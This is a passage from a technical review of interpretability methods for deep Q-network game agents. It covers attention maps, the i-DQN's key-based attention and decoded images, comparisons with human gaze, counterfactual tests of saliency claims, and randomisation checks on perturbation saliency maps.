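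The finer grid still does not locate information exactly. The layer beneath the attention is recurrent and can pass information from one cell to its neighbours at each step, so after ten frames a cell can hold traces of something that was ten cells away. Pham and Cangelosi found that in Space Invaders one of the agent's maps showed the enemies too far to the upper left and another too far to the lower left. They attribute this to overlapping windows, which let several cells represent the same object, but the recurrent layer could also contribute.

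### Explaining a DQN that already exists

RS-Rainbow, Free-Lunch Saliency, the Interpretable Feature Extractor and Mott and colleagues' agent all have to be trained from scratch. Their maps describe these new agents, which may play differently from the DQN to be explained, even if their average scores are similar.

Maruyama, Fukui and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch*, started from a finished DQN. It steers a robot through a furnished room with three actions: forward, turn left and turn right. The team froze all its weights and attached an extra branch to its convolutional layers. The branch produces one map for each action, averages each map into a score and turns the three scores into probabilities. It then learns to predict the DQN's choice a* by minimising

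−log p(a*|s)

The attention map is the average of the three action maps. Since the DQN's weights never change, it drives exactly as before.

Like the decision trees, this branch is a surrogate. It shares the DQN's convolutional features but learns its own mapping from them to an action. If the DQN turns left because of a chair, and the branch can predict the turn from the wall behind the chair, the map may highlight the wall. Averaging the three action maps can also make a region look bright when it raises all three scores equally and so doesn't favour any action.

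The team tested the maps by deleting areas of the image, starting with those brightest on the map, and counting the DQN's original action as correct. Accuracy fell faster than when they deleted random areas or followed the maps of VisualBackProp, an earlier method. Adding the brightest areas first also restored accuracy faster. In another test, they kept the same image and changed the direction of the next waypoint, which the network receives as a number. When the waypoint moved to the right, the map shifted to furniture on the right. The map therefore depends on the task as well as the image, but it covers only image pixels, so it can't show that the waypoint caused the turn.

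Saliency maps can also explain a finished DQN, and they don't need a second set of trained layers. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied them to DQNs and three other types of agent. They marked the pixels of each object in 50 frames, added up the saliency inside each object and averaged over the frames. They used the same frames throughout training, so they could attribute any change in the totals to the network's weights. The totals are less detailed than the maps but more useful, because they show, for example, how strongly the output depends on the ball compared with the paddle.

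### Comparing the maps with human gaze

A map can cover the right pixels and still be hard to judge, because nobody knows in advance what the network should attend to. Several teams have used human eye movements as a reference. Nikulin and colleagues took theirs from Atari-HEAD, a set of 44 hours of recorded play, and compared them with the maps in three ways:

- Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) is the measure that Mousavi and colleagues used for clicks, in standard deviations above the map's average, applied here to the points people looked at. A map unrelated to gaze scores about 0.
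- KL divergence measures how far the distribution of gaze differs from the distribution of brightness. Lower is better.
- Shuffled AUC measures how well the map separates the points people looked at in this frame from points they looked at in other frames. Chance is 0.5. A map gains nothing here just by being bright in the middle, where people tend to look anyway.

The table gives NSS first and shuffled AUC second. All four agents trained with PPO.

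| Attention module | Breakout | Enduro | Ms. Pac-Man | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARQN without LSTM | 1.34 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.53 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.50 | 1.90 / 0.68 |
| RS-Rainbow's module | 0.95 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.63 | 1.78 / 0.68 |
| Sparse | 0.51 / 0.53 | 1.59 / 0.53 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.56 / 0.45 | 1.66 / 0.66 |
| Dense | 1.39 / 0.70 | 0.63 / 0.58 | −0.14 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.69 | −0.23 / 0.42 |

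Nikulin and colleagues found no clear winner among the models, and none is clearly best on KL divergence either. They also concluded that every model did better than chance, but Dense has a negative NSS in two games. The measures can give very different results. Sparse has by far the best NSS in Enduro, but its shuffled AUC of 0.53 is close to chance. Much of its apparent agreement with human gaze may come from its maps' bias toward the centre of the screen.

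*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human gaze with perturbation saliency maps, mostly from PPO agents. A model trained on Atari-HEAD predicted where a person would look in the agents' own frames. The average correlation between the predicted gaze maps and the saliency maps was 0.17 before the agents were trained and 0.32 afterwards. More than half of the final correlation was therefore present in untrained networks, probably because moving or high-contrast objects affect any convolutional network.

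As the agents trained, their scores rose along with their maps' similarity to human gaze, with an average correlation of 0.81. Among other agents, including DQN and Rainbow, the better players also tended to have more human-like maps, with an average correlation of 0.63 over five games. Agreement with gaze is some evidence that an agent has learned to pick out relevant objects. It doesn't show that attending to those objects caused the better play, since training improves many things at once.

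Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to classify the agents' mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less like human gaze than usual, and in one example the agent did not attend to an enemy that a person would have watched. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze than usual. One Ms. Pac-Man agent's map covered both its own character and the ghost, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

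An agent can also play well while its map differs from human gaze. Eye-tracking records only where the eyes point, and people also use peripheral vision and memory. A player who has just checked the oxygen gauge in Seaquest can remember the reading, but a DQN without a memory has to get it from the current frames. A network processes the whole screen at once, while a person has to choose where to look. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) shows a strong PPO agent for Breakout whose map covers more regions than human gaze does. Mott and colleagues' agents often attended to an empty spot as a trip-wire and moved when a ball or bullet crossed it.

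Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, compared amateur players with DQN-type agents that outscored people on average. For each group, they trained a network to predict the recorded moves from as few parts of the screen as possible. The resulting attention maps were sparser and closer to actual gaze for the humans than for the agents. These maps come from models of recorded play, not from inside the agents, so they show which parts of the screen help predict a move. An agent could have chosen the same move using other parts.

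## The i-DQN: attention over stored keys instead of pixels

An attention map over the screen shows which regions the network weighted, but not what it computed from them. To avoid this problem, Annasamy and Sycara placed the attention at the output end of the network. Their i-DQN (interpretable DQN) stores a small set of learned vectors, called keys, each paired with a fixed amount of future reward, and it weights these keys instead of screen regions. Its attention map shows which return the network predicts for each action. The map doesn't show which pixels led to that prediction, so they also decoded the keys into images to see what the network responds to in general.

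### From the frame to the expected return

The i-DQN passes the usual four frames through three convolutional layers, and one more layer outputs a vector h(s) of 256 numbers. The network then compares h(s) with its keys, which are also vectors of 256 numbers. Each action has 20 keys, so Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, has 180. Before training, the program draws 20 random values between −25 and 25, one for each of an action's keys. Every action uses the same 20 values, which stay fixed while training adjusts the keys.

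For each action, the usual softmax turns the match scores h(s)·kᵢ into weights wᵢ. The Q-value is the weighted sum of the fixed values vᵢ:

Q(s,a) = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Suppose an action has only three keys, with values of −25, 0 and 25, and the current state gives them weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The Q-value is 0.1 × (−25) + 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 25 = 15. An ordinary DQN would output only the 15. The weights also show that the network treats a large gain as likely and a large loss as possible.

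The attention map is a grid with a row for each action and a column for each value, and darker cells mean higher weights. Each key contributes exactly wᵢvᵢ to the Q-value, so anyone who knows the 20 values can calculate every Q-value from the grid. DARQN's map of screen regions, by contrast, leaves out the later steps of the calculation. Comparing two rows of the i-DQN grid also shows why the agent prefers one action to another, in terms of expected returns.

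However, attention over the keys does not explain any of the steps from the pixels to h(s). To find out which pixels matter, Annasamy and Sycara use perturbation saliency, with a separate map for each action's Q-value.

### The spread of the weights

The weights also give a standard deviation, which measures how widely the expected returns vary:

U(s,a) = √(Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ² − Q(s,a)²)

In the example, the weighted average of the squared values is 500 and the square of the Q-value is 225, so U is √275, or about 16.6. The paper prints the two terms under the root in reverse order, which would give √−275. The reversed difference can never be positive, because an average of squares is at least as large as the square of the average. Annasamy and Sycara clearly intended the standard deviation, since they follow *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017). *Variational Bayes* (2019) describes that method as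 adding the standard deviation to the mean and taking the action with the highest total. During training, the i-DQN takes the action with the highest Q + 0.01U, so it tries uncertain actions more often.

The two standard deviations measure different things, though. The earlier method trains several Q-functions from different starting points and measures how much they disagree, which tends to be greatest where training data is scarce. The i-DQN has only one network, and its attention weights give a distribution over possible returns. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the source of this treatment of returns, stresses that such a distribution describes randomness in the agent's interactions with the game, not uncertainty about the game. If an action wins or loses 25 on the toss of a coin, the standard deviation of its return stays at 25 however often the agent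 tries it.

The bonus is also tiny. The spread U cannot exceed 25, so 0.01U is at most 0.25. Annasamy and Sycara tried factors of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found no significant effect on the scores, so the bonus may have contributed little to the agent's results. The spread is more useful for describing risk to someone reading the map.

### Four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

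L = L_Bellman + L_distributional + 0.05 L_reconstruction + 0.01 L_diversity

The Bellman error, which is the same as in any DQN, makes the Q-values useful for play but does little to make the network readable, because many sets of weights give the same Q-value. With values of −25, 0 and 25, a Q-value of 15 can also come from weights of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 or from weights of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The Bellman error alone would therefore not distinguish a risky action from a safe one.

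The distributional error gives each weight a meaning of its own. Take the best action in the next state and treat its weights as probabilities of future returns. Multiply each value by γ, add the reward, and share the probability of the result between the two nearest of the fixed values. This gives target probabilities pᵢ, and the error is

L_distributional = −Σᵢ pᵢ log wᵢ

(The paper's version omits the logarithm, but the paper describes the error as a cross-entropy, which requires one.) Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the next state has the weights from the example. The values −25, 0 and 25 become −23.75, 1 and 25.75, and the last counts as 25 because it is outside the range. Sharing each weight between the two nearest original values gives targets of 0.095, 0.197 and 0.708. A weight of 0.7 on the value 25 now means roughly a 70 per cent chance of a return of that size.

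*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* shows how such probabilities can distinguish losing actions from safe ones in a Space Invaders frame. Three of the actions would release the laser too early and eventually lose the game. The network gave each of these a substantial probability of a return of 0, while the distributions for the safe actions were similar to each other. A single Q-value would have averaged the losing and surviving outcomes.

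Because the calculation cuts off returns at the end of the range, the top value means "25 or more". In the example, the targets average 15.3, while the ordinary Bellman target is 15.85. The cut-off may matter a great deal for the i-DQN because its listed settings don't limit rewards to 1 and −1. A pellet in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, so three in quick succession are enough to pass 25. Returns can exceed the range even with limited rewards. *Rainbow* (2017), which introduced the agent of that name, reports that actual returns often exceeded its top value of 10. If most of the weight in Ms. Pac-Man lies on the top value, the map can't distinguish a good position from an excellent one.

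The reconstruction error makes it possible to turn keys into images. A decoder, roughly the convolutional layers in reverse, redraws the frames from h(s), and the error is half the sum of squared differences between the redrawn pixels and the originals. Minimizing this error forces h(s) to retain much of what is on the screen, including scenery that has no effect on the Q-values. The error also counts every pixel equally, so blurring a small pellet adds very little to it, however many points the pellet is worth.

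The diversity error is ‖AAᵀ − I‖², where A has one row of 20 weights for each of the 32 states in a training batch. Each diagonal entry of AAᵀ is the sum of one state's squared weights, which is 0.54 in the example and reaches 1 only if a single key has all the weight. Every other entry measures how much two states use the same keys, and minimizing the error pushes it towards 0. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) introduced this term to keep several attention patterns over one sentence from focusing on the same words. Without the term, the i-DQN could end up using only a few of the keys for each action.

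The penalty helps produce clear maps but also makes them harder to trust. It favours concentrated weights whether or not the outcome is certain, so a single dark cell may reflect the penalty as well as the network's confidence. It also penalises two states that rightly use the same key because both have an expected return of 25. With 32 states and 20 keys, some overlap is unavoidable. One of the paper's maps for Pong puts a very high weight on −25 for moving left. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so no real return can be that low, and the weight marks the move as bad but can't be a literal forecast.

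### Turning keys into pictures

The keys and h(s) have the same length, so the decoder that reconstructs a frame from h(s) can also produce an image from a key. Annasamy and Sycara call this inverting the key. They regard the image as a global explanation because it doesn't depend on any current frame. The image for "right, 25" should show what the screen looks like when the network predicts a return of 25 from moving right.

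For Ms. Pac-Man, the images for a return of 25 contained yellow blobs in many positions, which differed between actions. Annasamy and Sycara suggest that the blobs are Pac-Man and that the network has memorised positions. On this account, if Pac-Man is at one of the positions in the image for "right", the agent goes right and expects a return of 25. They show several frames that fit this explanation. In Space Invaders, the images seemed to show particular combinations of player's gun and alien ship positions. Actions the agent took more often had cleaner images.

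However, blobs in many places can also appear without memorisation. Suppose a network had learned a sound general rule for when to go right, and the rule applied to frames with Pac-Man in fifty different places. A key that matched all fifty frames would probably also decode into a blur of yellow blobs.

The softmax creates a further difficulty. Adding the same vector c to all 20 keys of one action changes every match score by the same amount, h(s)·c, so the weights, the Q-value and the four errors do not change. But the decoder's input does change, and it may draw a different picture for each key than it did before. The network's behaviour depends only on the differences between an action's keys, so it does not determine what any single key should look like.

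Annasamy and Sycara offer some evidence that the learned keys are sensibly placed. They plotted keys and states with t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The states formed well-separated clusters for different actions, and the keys lay among them. A Double DQN, a variant of the DQN that reduces overestimated Q-values, did not separate the states as clearly. However, t-SNE preserves neighbours better than distances, and the decoder was never trained on keys. When they moved step by step from a key to the vector of a real frame, most points along the way decoded into images, but the shapes and colours of objects were not always clear at the key itself.

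*Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* treats the keys as something like cluster centres, which an ordinary network would not reveal. But apart from constant terms, the last layer of a distributional DQN already does the same computation: it compares h(s) with a set of learned vectors and applies a softmax. The weights leading to each output act as a key. The i-DQN differs mainly in its decoder, which is trained on the same 256 numbers.

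### How often the pictures predict the move

If the decoded images explain the agent, they should predict its actions. Annasamy and Sycara compared each frame of Ms. Pac-Man with all the decoded images using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two images that differ only in overall brightness and 0 for two with no bright pixels in common. They applied a softmax to the similarities to get new weights, then used the usual formulas to compute Q-values, spreads and an action. The agreement score is the percentage of frames in which this action matched the agent's own, averaged over five runs.

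| Decoder | Full-size colour frames | Small grey frames |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 30.76 | 19.87 |
| Variational, β = 0 | 29.78 | 18.14 |
| Variational, β = 0.01 | 16.80 | 10.97 |
| Deeper variational, β = 0 | 23.73 | 14.56 |

A variational autoencoder is a decoder design with an extra term, weighted by β, that should make the vector's numbers stand for separate features. Here even a small β produced images with almost no objects. The deeper network produced slightly clearer shapes of Pac-Man and the ghosts, but its images predicted the moves less well than the plain autoencoder's. An image that looks better to a person is therefore not necessarily a better explanation.

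The best score was about 31 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent for choosing at random among nine actions. But random choice is an easy standard to beat, because the agent favoured a few moves. Right, down-left and up-left together made up nearly 65 per cent of its moves, so the most common of them must account for at least about 22 per cent. Always guessing that move would score about twice as well as chance and better than every decoder on the grey frames.

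The test may also understate what the images contain. The cosine similarity of two images without negative pixels lies between 0 and 1, while the match scores inside the network have no such limit. With cosine similarity, the softmax can give the best match at most about 2.7 times the weight of the worst. The weights differ even less in Ms. Pac-Man because its frames share the same maze. All nine Q-values are then close to the plain average of the 20 values, so slight differences decide the action.

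Annasamy and Sycara say that 80 to 90 per cent agreement would have suggested that the network was memorising arrangements of objects. They attribute the shortfall partly to the decoder, which has to draw keys it never saw in training. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the images are weak evidence for memorisation.

### Scores and the cost of clearer pictures

Annasamy and Sycara wanted to make a network interpretable without losing much performance. They trained the i-DQN on eight Atari games for 10 million frames. The table compares its results with those of their own Double DQN at the same stage of training, and with the scores of three fully trained agents, taken from *Rainbow*.

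| Game | Double DQN, 10M frames | i-DQN, 10M frames | Double DQN, 200M | Distributional DQN, 200M | Rainbow, 200M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,533 | 2,381 | 3,748 | 4,056 | 9,492 |
| Freeway | 22.5 | 28.8 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 34.0 |
| Frostbite | 754 | 3,968 | 1,683 | 3,938 | 9,591 |
| Gravitar | 280 | 517 | 412 | 681 | 1,419 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,251 | 6,132 | 2,711 | 3,769 | 5,380 |
| Q*bert | 10,227 | 19,138 | 15,089 | 16,956 | 33,818 |
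| Space Invaders | 563 | 979 | 2,526 | 6,869 | 18,789 |
| Venture | 71 | 985 | 98 | 1,107 | 5.5 |

The i-DQN beat the Double DQN on all eight games at 10 million frames but took about twice as long to train. It also beat the fully trained distributional DQN on three games. Annasamy and Sycara left Rainbow's scores out of their comparison, and Rainbow did better than the i-DQN on six of the eight games.

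The i-DQN was trained and scored differently from the fully trained agents, so their scores are not directly comparable. The i-DQN's figures average the best training score from each of three runs. The others come from 200 test games played by the best saved version of each agent, and those agents had trained on twenty times as many frames. They also learned from rewards that were limited in size, while the i-DQN learned from full-size rewards, which could help in Ms. Pac-Man, where a ghost is worth far more than a pellet. Even in the comparison at 10 million frames, the Double DQN differs from the i-DQN in its exploration method as well as its network, because it explored by moving at random. Still, the scores show that a network with only 20 keys per action can learn to play several games well.

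On Ms. Pac-Man, Annasamy and Sycara varied the weights of the errors, with three runs for each setting. Raising the weight on reconstruction from 0.05 to 0.5 gave better-looking images but cut the score to 3,245, and a weight of 5 cut it to 3,013. They describe this as a drop of about 45 per cent. One plausible reason is that h(s) has only 256 numbers, and those that record the scenery can't be used to predict rewards.

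Putting less emphasis on the images did not always raise the score, however. When the researchers multiplied the Bellman and distributional weights by ten, making reconstruction count for relatively less, the score was 5,267, about 12 per cent below normal, and the game's objects sometimes disappeared from the images. A little reconstruction may therefore help the network learn, although the change also reduced the relative weight of the diversity error. Three runs on one game are too few to show which balance is best.

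### The extra pellet and the inverted invaders

The blobs suggested that the agent had memorised positions, so Annasamy and Sycara created situations it had not met in training. The game software did not let them edit the state directly, so they had to reach each situation by playing the game themselves.

In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves. The attention map showed high confidence in those moves at first. They concluded that h(s) had probably not encoded the pellet at all.

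In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left. Against a triangular formation of ships that it had met in training, this worked and the agent advanced to the next level. When the triangle was upside down, the agent did the same thing and failed to clear the ships. Annasamy and Sycara inferred that the network had learned shallow features of particular situations and did not model how objects interact.

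They also built an impossible frame by overlaying four Ms. Pac-Man training frames and keeping each pixel's brightest value. The map strongly highlighted all four actions from the original frames, and the saliency map for each action picked out nearly the same area as before. This fits the idea that each key responds to its own part of the maze. But the pair call such a frame probably meaningless, and a network's response to an impossible screen is weak evidence of how it plays.

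These tests go further than most work of the time. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that rested on saliency maps. Only three were accompanied by any further experiment, and two of those experiments were the pellet and inverted-invader tests.

Still, the paper gives only a handful of chosen examples and no success rate. The pellet test also has another possible explanation, because no Q-value in the i-DQN can exceed the highest of its 20 values. If that value already had nearly all the weight, 10 more points could not have raised the Q-value, and the agent might have ignored the pellet even if h(s) had registered it. Comparing h(s) with and without the pellet would have helped to tell the two explanations apart. The paper also shows a similar failure in a Double DQN, which has no such ceiling, so the ceiling is unlikely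 to be the full explanation. But a Double DQN has no keys either, so its failure does not confirm that the decoded keys describe how the i-DQN chooses its moves.

*Rainbow* provides broader evidence of memorisation in agents of this kind. It tested each trained agent both from the normal start of the game, after a short random wait, and from points that human experts had reached early in their own games. On a scale where a human expert scores 100 per cent, the Rainbow agent's median over 57 games was 223 per cent from normal starts and 153 per cent from the human ones. The distributional DQN's median fell from 164 to 125 per cent. These drops suggest that the agents depend partly on paths familiar from training, but they can't show which features of the screen the agents rely on. Finding that out requires making many controlled changes to the state of the game and counting how often the agent's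 behaviour changes.

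## Testing the maps by changing the game

Researchers often use the bright areas on a map to infer what an agent has learned, for instance that it aims at a gap in the wall or avoids enemies. A counterfactual test checks the inference by changing the state of the game and seeing whether the agent then behaves as expected. Annasamy and Sycara tried a few such changes by hand. Atrey and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure and applied it to two Atari games.

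### Forty-six claims and three tests

They first surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that rested on maps of this kind. All 46 equated the bright areas with what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Annasamy and Sycara tested two of these. For the third, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen was low, so they watched it play several more games and found that it died mainly of suffocation.

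Nine of the claims rested on attention maps, five from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues, and none of the nine had been tested. That judgment may be slightly too strict, since Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into Seaquest, which bears on their claim that the agent attends to enemies. The survey also lists 17 claims about RS-Rainbow under gradient maps, although that agent's maps use gradients only to trace attention weights back to the pixels. If these count as attention claims, the total is 26 out of 46, and the survey still lists no tests of them.

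Some claims would be hard to test. One is that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim.

### Turning a claim into a prediction

Their remedy is to write every claim in the same form: X is salient, so the agent has learned R, which produces behaviour B. In Breakout, X might be the bricks, R the ability to recognise a partly finished tunnel through them, and B steering the ball towards the tunnel. If the agent has learned R, the map should show the same pattern wherever the tunnel is.

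Checking this requires the right kind of change. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three:

| Change | State of the game | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to the pixels |
| Semantics-preserving | Different | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Different | Different | Moving the player to a new position |

Perturbation saliency relies mostly on distortions, and the game could often never draw the blurred frame, so the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play. A fat-hand change alters several things at once. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so nobody can tell which difference caused the agent's reaction. The changes useful for testing a claim are those that alter the game but preserve the concept.

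Atrey and colleagues made their changes in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a program can set the position of every object. The game then draws the new frame as usual. They trained agents for 40 million steps with A2C, an actor-critic method in which the network outputs action probabilities and one value for the state. For each altered state, they drew gradient maps, perturbation maps and object maps. To make an object map, they painted over one whole object with the background colour and measured how much the output changed.

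### The Breakout tunnel

In a famous case, a Breakout agent digs a tunnel through one side of the wall, sends the ball behind it and scores heavily. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel. To test whether the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, Atrey and colleagues shifted all the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern did not reappear on the other side. Reflecting the ball, paddle and bricks together did not preserve it either.

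The brightness of the tunnel therefore depended on its location. Atrey and colleagues appropriately conclude only that the aiming hypothesis does not hold for all possible tunnels. They plot the result for selected frames but give no summary figure, and they measured only the map, not how often the agent hit the ball into the displaced tunnel. An agent that had mostly dug tunnels on one side might aim well only there, and the first map would then be accurate for the games the agent normally plays.

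### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's figure, possibly because the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The game is deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same score.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps, replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 just as often, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps, recording the reward and the average saliency in a box around the display. All four altered the total reward, typically because the agent died early, but hardly affected the saliency of the display.

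They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For object maps, the correlations were 0.27 for resets, 0.14 for random numbers, 0.04 for a fixed score and 0.12 for the countdown. The paper calls all but one of these statistically insignificant, but in its own table only the fixed score is insignificant. The p-values also match a calculation that treats 1,000 successive time steps as independent observations, which makes them too small. Either way, the relationship is weak, since even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7.5 per cent of the variation.

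The experiment partly supports the map. False scores harmed the agent's play, so the network did use those pixels, but the map could not show what it used them for or which false scores would harm play the most. It is unclear whether the saliency should have changed, because a saliency map measures how sensitive the output is to the display, and a network can be equally sensitive to a true score and a false one.

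### Enemies in Amidar

Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the maps than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognise nearby danger. Atrey and colleagues first measured the distance and saliency of each of the five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. If the agent had learned to recognise nearby danger, distance and saliency would be clearly negatively correlated in both cases.

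| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, normal play | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would match the p-value of 0.35 printed beside it.)

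The paper describes the object maps as showing no correlation, which is roughly right except for enemy 4. In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were close during normal play, so a person watching these maps would have noticed a real pattern. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern disappeared for four of the five and remained only weakly for the first. Most of the original correlation probably came from something else that tends to accompany a nearby enemy, perhaps a particular part of the board.

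As in Breakout, the test examined the saliency map rather than the agent's behaviour. The agent might avoid nearby enemies well even if its saliency doesn't follow their distance. For the gradient maps, the table of results after moving the enemies lists a correlation of 0 and a p-value of 0 in every row. These can't both be right, so that part of the study is best set aside.

### What carries over to attention in a DQN

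Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can help explore an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. They tested neither a DQN nor an attention map, and they call their choice of model arbitrary because they were mainly proposing a method. Their agents share the DQN's convolutional layers but output action probabilities.

The objection to distorted frames doesn't apply to attention maps, because an attention layer computes its weights from the frame the game drew. But attention maps are no better at showing which concept a bright region represents. If DARQN gives a high weight to the region around a Breakout tunnel, the weight might reflect the tunnel, its location, or the ball passing through it, and only varying these separately would show which. The specific numbers from one network don't carry over to another, which could respond differently to the same changes.

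Running these tests on DARQN would also raise two practical problems. The Amidar study measured each enemy's saliency in a box 7 pixels square, while a single DARQN weight covers a patch 36 pixels wide on the reduced screen. Atrey and colleagues also warn that repeated changes would work poorly on recurrent agents, which can remember what the game looked like before. The agent would need to start fresh in each altered game, or at least have a memory consistent with the new state.

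### Can the same output come from different weights?

A more direct test leaves the input alone and changes the attention weights, as Jain and Wallace did with text classifiers. To find out whether a trained model could produce such weights itself, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to match the first model's predictions while using different attention. Its loss for each text was

L = TVD(ŷ₂, ŷ₁) − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

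where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of each model. TVD, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predictions. A larger λ rewards a greater KL divergence between the two sets of weights.

On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights was 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.693. A properly trained model can therefore make nearly the same predictions with a very different attention map, which supports Jain and Wallace's main point. However, setting the weights by hand had made this look easier than it is, because the researchers could choose new weights for each text separately.

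Wiegreffe and Pinter also asked whether the original weights were better in other ways. They built a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours and combines the results using weights fixed in advance. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes records |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
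| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Original attention model | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Second model, trained to differ | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights helped most, so they did pick out words that carry information about the answer. On film reviews, the second model's weights were worse than no weighting. Still, this test measures how useful the weights are to a different classifier. The original model could have weighted an informative word highly and then made little use of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on whether the goal is a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output.

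A DQN with attention might be harder to imitate in this way. The film-review model reduces about 179 words to a single probability, so many different sets of attention weights can give the same output, while an imitation of a DQN has to reproduce up to 18 Q-values. But the DQN's regions overlap so much that attention could probably move between neighbouring ones with little effect on the Q-values.

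Later work qualifies the general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a review which found that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the classifier's decision changed. Attention weight combined with its gradient predicted the words' importance better than the weight alone. This fits the DARQN arithmetic above.

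Even for a single design, the result can differ between datasets. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studied a detector of faked speech whose attention layer weights the 13 layers of a speech network. The researchers removed each layer and checked whether removing those with high weights increased errors the most. It did for replayed recordings but not for synthetic speech, the two standard tasks. The attention map for synthetic speech was sharp and hardly changed when the researchers resampled the data, so a sharp, stable map is not necessarily faithful.

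### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A map that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied this test to DQNs trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They replaced the learned parameters with random ones layer by layer, starting with the output layer and working backward. At each stage, they generated new saliency maps for 1,000 states per game and measured their similarity to the originals.

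Most of the five methods passed, but the maps from the perturbation method of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer became random. That layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action, so this is a serious failing. Blackening patches of the frame instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Measuring the change in only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of adding up the changes for all actions, made the maps depend much more strongly on the learned parameters.

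The algebra suggests a reason. Let h be the activations just before the output layer, and suppose that a blurred patch changes them by Δh. If wₐ is the vector of output weights for action a, the original score is

S = ½ Σₐ (wₐ · Δh)²

With n actions and independent random weights that have mean 0 and variance σ², the average value of S is ½nσ²|Δh|², so the brightness of each patch depends, on average, only on how much the patch disturbs h. The map can therefore look convincing even if the output layer has not been trained on the game. For a single action, the change is wₐ · Δh, whose sign depends on the weights, so random weights scramble the map.

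Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the network's parameters. To find out whether the maps marked the right pixels, Huber and colleagues covered the whole frame and uncovered it 84 pixels at a time, starting with those brightest in the map. They measured how quickly two quantities recovered: the Q-value, and the chosen action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. In Ms. Pac-Man with a black covering, Puri and colleagues' method scored 1.70 on the advantage, against 1.23 for simple occlusion and 0.06 for random maps. On the Q-value, occlusion led with 3.08, against 0.83 for Puri and colleagues' method and 0.53 for random maps. The methods' ranking therefore depended on which quantity was measured, as the distinction between explaining a Q-value and explaining a choice would suggest.

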